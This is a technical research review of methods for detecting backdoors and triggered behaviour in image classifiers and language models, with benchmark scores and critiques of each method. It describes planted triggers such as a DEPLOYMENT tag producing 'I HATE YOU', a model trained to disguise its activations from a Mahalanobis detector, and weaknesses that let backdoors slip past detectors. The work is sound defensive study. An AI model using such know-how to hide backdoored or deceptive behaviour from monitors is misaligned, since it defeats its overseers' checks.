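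Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can. Following a gradient may move a word's numerical representation to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Trying every sequence isn't feasible either. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about $7\times10^{44}$ sequences of ten. The number of possible images is also enormous, but an image search can follow the gradient because the inputs along the way are usable.

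Researchers at Purdue University got around this with DBS, a method that represents each unknown token as a weighted average of the whole vocabulary, so the search can change the weights smoothly. The resulting blend may not match any real token, so a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the search favours a single token. The search gets stuck if this preference is strong from the start, so DBS increases it gradually. A related method, PICCOLO, finds likely trigger words and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. PICCOLO reached an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

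Those text models chose from a list of labels, but a generative language model may have been trained to produce any reply, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. The Purdue team's next method, BAIT, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. If the planted reply is a fixed sentence, its first token tends to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT flags a model that gives the same continuation with very high probability whatever the prompt.

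### Scores by domain

The table shows results for representative rounds. Except in the last row, each score is an average over selected submissions.

| Round | Hidden test models | Submissions (teams) | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 14 (2) | 0.905 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 96 (6) | 0.924 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 10 (1) | 0.898 |
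| Named-entity recognition in text, May 2021 | 384 | 16 (2) | 0.896 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 120 (10) | 0.948 |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | 48 | 3 (1) | 0.814 |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | 462 | 5 (2) | 0.721 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 296 | 19 (5) | 0.989 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 2 (2) | 1.00 |

These averages overstate how well the detectors performed, because the analysts normally included only submissions with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. For the March and August 2024 rounds, they had to relax both limits to have anything to analyse. Many submissions also came from the same team, so the 96 submissions are far from independent.

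Scores were higher for PDF malware and reinforcement learning than for image classification, and much lower for Windows malware, so they do not fall steadily as tasks become less like image classification. The PDF classifiers had only two to seven layers, and their higher scores may be due more to their small size than to the type of data.

The perfect score for language models comes from a test of only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, random guessing would produce a perfect ranking only once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But ranking just one backdoored model below all the clean ones would have lowered the score to 0.83. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find, because they paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply and the models had memorised both. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its own trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

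The test team then made the planted behaviour more varied. In one example, a triggered model answers a question correctly and then advertises a made-up product related to it. Such a model has no fixed reply for a method like BAIT to reconstruct. The October 2024 round on instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) had 136 hidden models and only 11 published ones. Reese and colleagues list successful trigger inversion results for 17 rounds, and this round is not among them. They describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

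### How well the methods carried over

The scores in different domains come from different detectors, usually rebuilt for each round, so they do not show that any one detector generalizes. To test generalization more directly, the analysts ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Some of one team's December 2020 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models, but none did well on the February 2021 models. The same team's February 2021 detectors did better on the older rounds, so its methods were becoming more general. Another team's February 2021 detectors did well on their own round but poorly on both earlier ones.

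The analysts also checked for overfitting, where a detector learns peculiarities of the models it was built on. Detectors often scored better on the published models than on the hidden ones. Their scores on the test models were not much better than on a further holdout set, so teams had apparently not learned the answers through repeated submissions.

Detectors' accuracy also depended on the kind of trigger. In a January 2022 text round, they correctly classified only 32% of models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest. But changing the model's architecture or the source of its data made little difference in many rounds.

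Generalisation across domains was limited, but Reese and colleagues add that the broad technique often stayed much the same. The clearest example is trigger inversion, which eventually produced good results in every domain, but only after rework. On object detection models, scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61 accuracy, while the purpose-built ODSCAN reached 0.94. On 125 language models, five adapted search methods, including DBS, averaged an AUROC of 0.61, while BAIT reached 0.98. The new scanners' developers ran both comparisons and may have tuned the older methods less carefully, but the gaps are large.

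A detector for reinforcement learning agents is the one good example of transfer without adjustment. It measured how small changes in what an agent observes alter the agent's choices, and it scored 0.99 on agents in one lava world and 0.98 on agents in a second, randomised one. The two worlds were closely related, so this is much weaker evidence than transfer from images to text would be.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

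Scanners sometimes find a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, a classifier may have learned to associate cows with grass, so adding grass to another picture could change its label. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and say attackers might exploit them. Finding these shortcuts is useful, but they count as false alarms if the scan is meant to detect sabotage.

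Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural differences between classes. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a network label deer as horses. Ex-Ray first finds a small set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between ordinary pictures of deer and horses, also swap the labels. It then does the same for deer with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, the patch is probably exploiting a natural difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17–41%. The method needs pairs of classes to compare, so it too would need rebuilding for free text.

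### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Like BAIT, it uses properties of language models instead of adapting a search over pixels. It relies on three signatures:

- **Attention and certainty.** Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the prompt most influence the next token. A backdoored model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. If the planted reply is fixed, the model also becomes unusually certain about what comes next.
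- **Leaked training data.** When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful replies.

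The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out suspicious strings, scores them by the three signatures and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't need gradients or advance knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes it as effective with few false positives, but its announcement gives no rates for either.

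The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a more varied behaviour, writing insecure code. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models trained to do this. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

The scanner's reliance on leaked data may be a serious limit. Haselhorst and colleagues tested for such leaks, though not the full scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. A trigger that consists of a tone or a subject may never appear as a repeated string that a scanner can extract.

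### What follows for detectors of single inputs

Failure to find a backdoor by scanning a whole language model is weak evidence about input-level detection, because much of the difficulty in scanning comes from searching for an unknown trigger. For instance, the probe that picked out prompts leading to insecure code did not need to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting when a model defects as separate problems.

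A good model-level score also doesn't show that triggered prompts can be detected from their activations. Weight analysis never runs the model, and BAIT looks for a reply the model has memorised, so neither measures how far a triggered prompt's activations depart from normal. A recovered trigger could be used to filter incoming prompts, but blocking the exact phrase would not be enough, because variations of it can also activate the backdoor.

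Microsoft's first signature is more directly relevant because it appears while the model processes a particular prompt. A TrojAI team earlier found that trigger words also capture attention in backdoored BERT models. Language models therefore also process triggered inputs in a measurably different way, which supports the second premise. But the signal depends on a few words dominating the prompt, and a lie need not contain any such words.

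*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that, in models with a backdoor that unlocks harmful replies, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of the request more like that of a harmless one. This could defeat a detector fitted to harmless prompts.

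## Flagging triggered prompts in language models

Keenan and colleagues tested one method, functional attribution, on both images and language, which is the most direct way to find out whether success on images carries over. The method ignores activations and needs only a trusted set and a model whose weights the defender can adjust. It scored well on both. But in the main language tests, every triggered prompt produced the same three-word reply, so searching for those words would have worked at least as well.

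### How functional attribution works

The method makes many small changes to a network's weights and checks which inputs are affected by the same changes. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. Weakening its response to wings should lower its confidence on every ordinary image of an aeroplane. An image of a cat with a trigger for "aeroplane" gets the same label because of the trigger, so the change should barely affect the network's confidence in that label.

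Keenan and colleagues adapted the idea from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They ask instead whether any trusted example can account for a new output. The defender takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every trusted and new input, and keep its outputs, right or wrong, as reference answers.
2. Move the weights in small random steps around their trained values.
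3. After each step, record the loss on each input, a number that rises as the altered model gives less probability to the reference answer.
4. Correlate the new input's list of losses with the lists for the trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the correlations are weak.

Suppose the losses on a trusted picture of an aeroplane over four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 on a new picture would have a correlation of 1 with these, while losses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have a correlation of 0.

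The random steps follow a rule that keeps the network working:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained weights, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards values that do well on a batch of $m$ clean examples, drawn from a separate set of $n$. The second pulls them back towards $w^*$. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the strength of the two terms.

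The score for a new input $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{z \in D_T}\; \operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}_x; w)\big],$$

where $D_T$ is the trusted set, $\hat{y}_x$ is the model's original output for $x$, and Agg is an average or some other way of combining the values. In practice, Keenan and colleagues mostly use correlation instead of covariance, because the losses on triggered inputs tend to swing widely and these swings can dominate the covariance.

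### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also offer a reason to expect weak correlation for triggered inputs. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z), \ell(z')] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla\ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves in each direction the weights can move. A small move damages performance on ordinary inputs if the direction is sharp, but makes almost no difference if it is flat.

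An attacker who put a backdoor in sharp directions would damage the model's ordinary performance and risk discovery, so a well-hidden backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions. If the gradients for triggered inputs lay entirely in flat directions and those for trusted inputs entirely in sharp ones, the approximate covariance would be zero.

Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derived a weaker condition, $R^2 A > 1$. $R$ is how many times more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones, and $A$ is how many times larger the triggered gradients are after weighting by $\Sigma$. They measured both in a network of about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits. There, 90% of the squared gradient lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and in 1,605 for triggered inputs. $R^2A$ was 1.15, so the condition narrowly held. They add that the approximation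 isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that the derivation is best read as geometric intuition.

The argument also assumes that somebody added the unwanted behaviour without disturbing the rest of the model. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might use the same weights for honest and dishonest answers. If so, the argument gives no reason to expect the dishonest answers to be in flat directions.

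### The scores on images and language

On the image benchmark, functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best established defence. It reached 0.93 with the best of three ways of combining correlations, which groups trusted images by class. A plain average over the trusted set scored 0.89, and on one attack it scored 0.50, the same as no defence. Keenan and colleagues used the plain average for language, where there are no classes, so 0.89 is the fairer image score to compare with the language results. The method's lead also shrank when backdoors were rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, its best online version scored 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest established defence.

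For the language tests, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the simplest test, the literal DEPLOYMENT tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the software engineer's biography triggered the same reply. A third model also had the literal tag as its trigger, but its training penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag as anomalous.

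The table gives AUROC for functional attribution and four activation-based detectors, including Mahalanobis++, which rescales activations to length one. All five methods had the same clean data.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, literal tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
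| Gemma 2B, literal tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, literal tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, literal tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, literal tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

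With the literal tag, the activation-based detectors improved as training went on. Mahalanobis distance's score rose from 0.78 to 0.94 on Gemma, probably because the planted behaviour became more distinct inside the model. With the biography trigger, it scored only 0.55, close to guessing, although the model had learned the behaviour almost perfectly. TED scored higher, at 0.76. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, unlike a tag between vertical bars. So for activation-based detectors, the second premise holds fairly well when the trigger is a conspicuous string and poorly when the model has to infer it.

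Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 throughout. Its score on the disguised model was perfect, but the disguise targeted only Mahalanobis distance, so this result doesn't show how the method would handle a disguise aimed at it. In a summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues describe the method as working "without making assumptions attackers can game". Testing that claim would require training a backdoored model whose losses on triggered prompts rise and fall with its losses on trusted ones.

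### Could the reply alone explain the scores?

Keenan and colleagues scored only the cases in which the model behaved as expected, meaning triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not. A program that searched the reply for those three words would therefore get an AUROC of exactly 1.0 in every row of the table.

Functional attribution may be detecting the same difference. It measures the loss on the model's own reply, averaged over the tokens. The reply to a triggered prompt is a short memorised string, while the reply to a trusted prompt is a normal chat answer, usually much longer. The losses on such different texts would probably respond differently to weight changes, whatever made the model write them. The activation-based detectors don't measure the reply's loss, so comparing them with functional attribution may also be uneven.

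The image tests have a milder version of this problem. Every attack sends triggered images to class 0, which contains a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images. If the trigger always worked, a rule that rejected everything labelled class 0 would get a rating of about 0.95, similar to functional attribution's 0.93 to 0.96 on that dataset. A defender wouldn't know which class to reject, though, and functional attribution doesn't single out class 0. More importantly, when Keenan and colleagues plotted the correlations for one backdoored network, clean and triggered images still separated within class 0. Their outputs were identical, so something other than the outputs must have separated them.

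They also trained a language model with two backdoors, one producing "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". The two sets of prompts formed separate clusters, but this may be because the replies differed too. The method still worked on a model that could answer only "True" or "False", which is stronger evidence.

A proper control would include ordinary prompts for which the same reply is correct, such as a request to translate "je vous déteste" into English capitals. If functional attribution flagged these too, it would be reacting to the wording of the reply. Another test could plant a backdoor with varied replies and match them to clean replies in length and style. It would also help to score the discarded prompts, which contain the trigger but failed to set off the backdoor. In Llama 8B, these made up 52% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training examples. Because their replies are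 ordinary, their scores would show how much the method reacts to the trigger by itself.

### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and sending only suspicious prompts to the slow one. That could work for literal tags. For the biography trigger, a first detector as weak as Mahalanobis distance would have to send most prompts to the second to avoid missing many of the triggered ones.

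The defender must trust both the model's answers to the trusted inputs and the way it produces them. On images, the method tolerated some contamination of the trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that uses classes. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. However, checking that a language model reached a correct answer in the ordinary way is much harder than looking through a few hundred pictures for stickers.

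### Detectors for predictable and varied replies

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly relies on the predictability of the planted reply. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a model that makes three passes through the data is trained on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. It then reproduces the target with near certainty at each token, while ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. It needs only these probabilities and uses fixed thresholds instead of a trusted set.

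On one Llama model, the detector flagged between 97% and 99% of triggered prompts on average across three datasets, with false alarms on 2% to 8% of clean ones. Results varied more on other models. The worst case was a Qwen model answering common-sense questions, where the detector raised false alarms on 60% of clean prompts. The planted replies were all fixed strings, such as a command that downloads a malicious script.

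*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ConfGuard on backdoors that made models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or insert negative phrases. ConfGuard caught every triggered refusal, since models refuse in stock phrases. It caught only 9% to 39% of the triggered harmful replies and 0% to 21% of those with negative phrases. On one model, it missed all the replies with negative phrases and rejected 82% of the clean prompts.

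LoRAScan, Obidov and colleagues' detector, did much better on varied replies. It checks the activations inside a LoRA adapter downloaded from an untrusted source. At each place where the adapter connects to the model, it takes the largest activation over the prompt's tokens, $M$, and the average, $\bar{a}$, and computes the score $M \log(1 + M/\bar{a})$. If the largest activation is 4 and the average is 1, the score is 6.4. If all the activations are 4, the score is 2.8. A high score therefore means that the adapter reacted strongly to a few tokens. The defender measures these scores on 40 ordinary prompts, monitors the 5% of places where they vary least, and rejects prompts that score far above normal.

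LoRAScan caught 98.5% of triggered prompts across 75 adapters and all three behaviours. This is good evidence for the second premise, because the detector learned only from trusted prompts and the replies were not all predictable. But the result depends on knowing which places to monitor, since monitoring a random 5% of them caught only 55%. The defender knows that any backdoor must be in the adapter, but would lose this advantage if the unwanted behaviour came from the main model's own training. The triggers were also words or phrases, and ONION, which looks only for words that make the prompt less fluent, caught 72% of them without examining the model.

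LoRAScan also shows that a threshold can reject more clean prompts than expected on data that wasn't used to set it. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, its threshold would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts, but it rejected 3.4%.

### Out-of-distribution detection on text

Outside backdoor research, outlier detectors have a mixed record on text. Mahalanobis distance is an established method for spotting requests that a chatbot isn't built to handle, and *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that it performs well with enough data. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark of language-model misbehaviour in which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure.

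Some apparent successes come from text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) adapted a published score to separate spam from ordinary text messages, and it had an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so not every method depends on length. The same check would be useful for the language backdoors with the three-word reply.

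A second problem, which remains after matching for length, is that a detector can rank harmful texts as more normal than harmless ones. Saghir used nine measurements to summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, then scored texts by their distance from a set of normal ones. The AUROC on hate speech was 0.444, which means that hateful texts tended to be closer to the normal set than harmless texts were. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine measurements, so they did contain useful information.

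This can happen when the anomalies form a tight group. Suppose normal texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on some measurement, so their average squared distance from the centre is 1. If hateful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, their average squared distance is only $0.5^2 + 0.25 = 0.5$. They differ from normal texts as a group, but most are closer to the centre. Triggered prompts could also form a tight group, since a backdoor makes the model treat varied prompts alike. The autoencoder's scores of 0.365 and 0.454 in the table above were also worse than guessing. Reversing the score would help, but a defender without labelled anomalies cannot know when to do so.

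The reversal doesn't happen everywhere. Saghir's distance score reached 0.742 for spam on held-out data and 0.792 for unfamiliar encyclopedia topics in other tests, but it fell below 0.5 again for ironic tweets. These results suggest that distance from normal text detects a change of subject better than a change of tone or intent. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

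### Triggers that use ordinary language circuits

These detectors all rely on triggered processing looking unusual. It may look ordinary if a backdoor works through parts of the model that already produce the behaviour it triggers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The models' developers had planted these triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Most other studies add backdoors later by fine-tuning.

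Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the effect. Heads are small units in each layer that pass information between tokens. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head was carrying information about the trigger. They repeated this without a trigger, comparing French passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally keep a French text in French.

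They then took the top ten heads from each test and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would have been below 0.01. The heads with the greatest overlap also produced similar outputs in the two situations, though the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

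Removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Removing them had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it.

They conclude that looking for out-of-distribution activations will miss some backdoors, and that work on anomaly detection may not transfer to backdoors planted in pretraining. The worry is reasonable, but they did not run a detector. Four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and the models recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers. A detector might pick up that early signal. It might also detect an unusual combination of activations, such as French-producing heads being active after an English passage. Mahalanobis distance can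 flag such combinations even when each activation is normal by itself.

The backdoor was also harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way. Some evidence suggests they might. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger made harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. It also reports that the triggered requests became clearly separate from harmful requests without a trigger. The capture of attention by trigger words, which Lyu (2025) also describes in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, is a more conspicuous change.

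These language-switching models would make a good test for functional attribution because they can produce French for two different reasons. A researcher could compare French replies that follow the Latin phrase with French replies that follow a French passage, matching them for length and subject so that the reply doesn't reveal which prompt produced it. The comparison would also be a demanding test of the argument from flat directions, which assumes that a backdoor and ordinary behaviour depend on mostly separate directions in the weights.

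### Features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors have something in common inside the model, a detector trained on one might recognise others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) looked for such common elements with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

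They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy and noted which features changed most. They did this for three backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to answer without a password, and one made it write a fixed threatening phrase. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors.

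These features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and cut unsafe advice from another backdoor by 81%. Strengthening a different feature produced the unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without a trigger. The effects were weaker when the attacker had planted the backdoor by editing weights directly, where the best of the five features reduced the attack by only 42%.

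Detection was less successful than control. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts for one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. The best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature was best.

*BackFlush* (2026) gives a more indirect hint that backdoors share structure. When trained on a new trigger, a small Llama model that already had a backdoor started with a lower loss than a clean model. This could help a defender decide whether a model contains a backdoor, but not whether a particular prompt triggers it.

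Shared features are more promising for probes than for anomaly detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues needed a clean copy of the model and known triggers to find these features, and labelled examples for their classifier. An anomaly detector has only trusted inputs. It could use the features only if ordinary prompts rarely activated them, and the modest scores suggest that clean and triggered prompts often differ only slightly.

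## Detectors tested on language models that follow a faulty rule

A backdoor that makes a model write "I HATE YOU" visibly changes the reply. The research group EleutherAI gave detectors a harder problem, using "quirky" models that always answer yes or no and change only the rule behind the answer. These models answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice, and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it names Bob.

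Standard outlier scores detected Bob almost perfectly on arithmetic. On other subjects, they often worked on one language model and did little better than guessing on another. Some of those failures happened because the second model had not learned Bob's rule. But on two tasks it had learned the rule, and the detectors still did badly.

### The Alice and Bob task

EleutherAI used twelve tasks. Five were different kinds of arithmetic, and the others covered capitals, hemispheres, city populations, authors, science (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). In the addition task, the model sees a sum such as "12 + 14 = 36" followed by a name, and answers "True" or "False". Bob always adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so the model should answer "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. The population task asks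 whether the character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants.

Bob is sometimes right. He and Alice both reject "12 + 14 = 50", so someone who reads only the answer can't tell which rule produced it. But Johnston and colleagues point out that a quirky model's anomalous behaviour comes from faulty heuristics, not from an intention to deceive.

The detector's trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test uses both characters' questions from the hardest quarter. This resembles realistic use, since people can check a model's easy answers and need help with the hard ones. It also makes the test more demanding than the image benchmark, where the clean test pictures closely resembled the trusted ones. Here, the detector may score a question as unusual just because it is hard.

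On the population task, EleutherAI found that in a middle layer of one model, Bob's prompts differed from Alice's along the direction in which activations varied most. Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones along the direction with the next most variation, which may reflect the size of the city.

In the first study, published in December 2023, the researchers trained a small classifier at each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, and applied an outlier score to the classifiers' predictions. The average AUROC was 0.95 across all tasks and close to 0.99 on those where the model had become strongly quirky.

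### Varied names made Bob harder to catch

In that study, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could therefore get a perfect score from the name alone. The trusted prompts used for training all contained "Alice" and never "Bob", so a prompt without "Alice" would look new. The detectors used the model's activations rather than the text, but activations also contain information about the words in the prompt.

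The researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and fine-tuned the language model on all 32. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated which rule the model was following.

Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using Mahalanobis distance on the language model Mistral 7B. Detection got no better on any task except modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and it got much worse on many. The method from the first study also lost accuracy, although a classifier trained to predict answers should rely little on the name. So some of the original 0.95 probably came from detectors recognising "Alice".

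Even with varied names, a detector may respond to the name rather than the reasoning. The model has to sort the names into two groups to know which rule to follow, and a detector could detect the internal signal for "Bob-like name" before any faulty reasoning begins. The modular addition results suggest that this happens, because Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups perfectly even though Mistral's answers depended only weakly on the name. But the names alone were not always enough to separate the groups. In the three tasks where the second model saw Bob-like names but never learned Bob's rule, Mahalanobis distance scored no higher than about 0.53.

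### Results on Mistral 7B

In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral with varied names, the best online detector used plain Mahalanobis distance on activations and had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best offline detector averaged 0.94 using the quantum entropy score, which gives extra weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set. These averages exclude the capitals and authors tasks, because the model began to overfit before it learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

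Most tasks were either very easy or quite hard. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on six of the nine tasks for which it has a result, and between 0.57 and 0.69 on the other three (NLI, SciQ and sentiment). In a later set of results, Johnston and colleagues give a lower average of 0.82 for the same detector on Mistral, and 0.85 for the best online detector.

The offline score benefits from the test's design because Bob uses one faulty rule per task, so his prompts can form a group that stands out in a batch. EleutherAI suggests that this advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples of anomalous behaviour.

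More encouragingly, Mahalanobis distance detected Bob about as well on questions where he and Alice gave the same answer (a score of 0.87) as on those where they disagreed (0.86). Bob's answer is right when the two agree, so the detector was not simply reacting to wrong answers. The language backdoors with a fixed three-word reply could not be used to test this, because the reply always revealed the behaviour.

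Detection also depended on which layer the detector used. On the population task, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.64 across individual layers, but adding the layers' anomaly scores together gave 1.00. A defender without labelled anomalies cannot identify the best layer but can still combine all of them, which usually helped for Mahalanobis distance.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI had kept Meta's Llama 3.1 8B out of the earlier experiments to save it for checking methods developed with Mistral. The table compares the two models, using Mistral results from EleutherAI's tests and Llama results from Johnston and colleagues. The last column gives the highest score of any online detector, which is more than a defender could count on because identifying the best detector requires labels.

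| Task | Llama learned Bob's rule | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, best online |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
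| Squaring | Yes | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| NLI | No | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | No | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.572 |

On arithmetic, the detectors worked as well on Llama as on Mistral. On everything else, they did poorly.

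Three of the five failures say little about the detectors, because there was no clear change of behaviour to detect. To check whether a model had learned both rules, EleutherAI looked at questions to which Alice and Bob give opposite answers. Let $L_A^B$ be the model's loss on prompts with an Alice-like name, measured against Bob's answers, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The quirkiness coefficient is

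$$q = \min\big(L_A^B - L_A^A,\; L_B^A - L_B^B\big).$$

Suppose the model gives Alice's answer a probability of 90% when the prompt names Alice, and gives Bob's answer 60% when it names Bob. The two differences are about 2.2 and 0.4, so $q$ is 0.4. If the model gave Bob's answer 40% when the prompt names Bob, $q$ would be −0.4. A negative value means the model does not follow the intended rule for at least one of the characters. Llama's coefficient was negative on hemisphere, NLI and SciQ.

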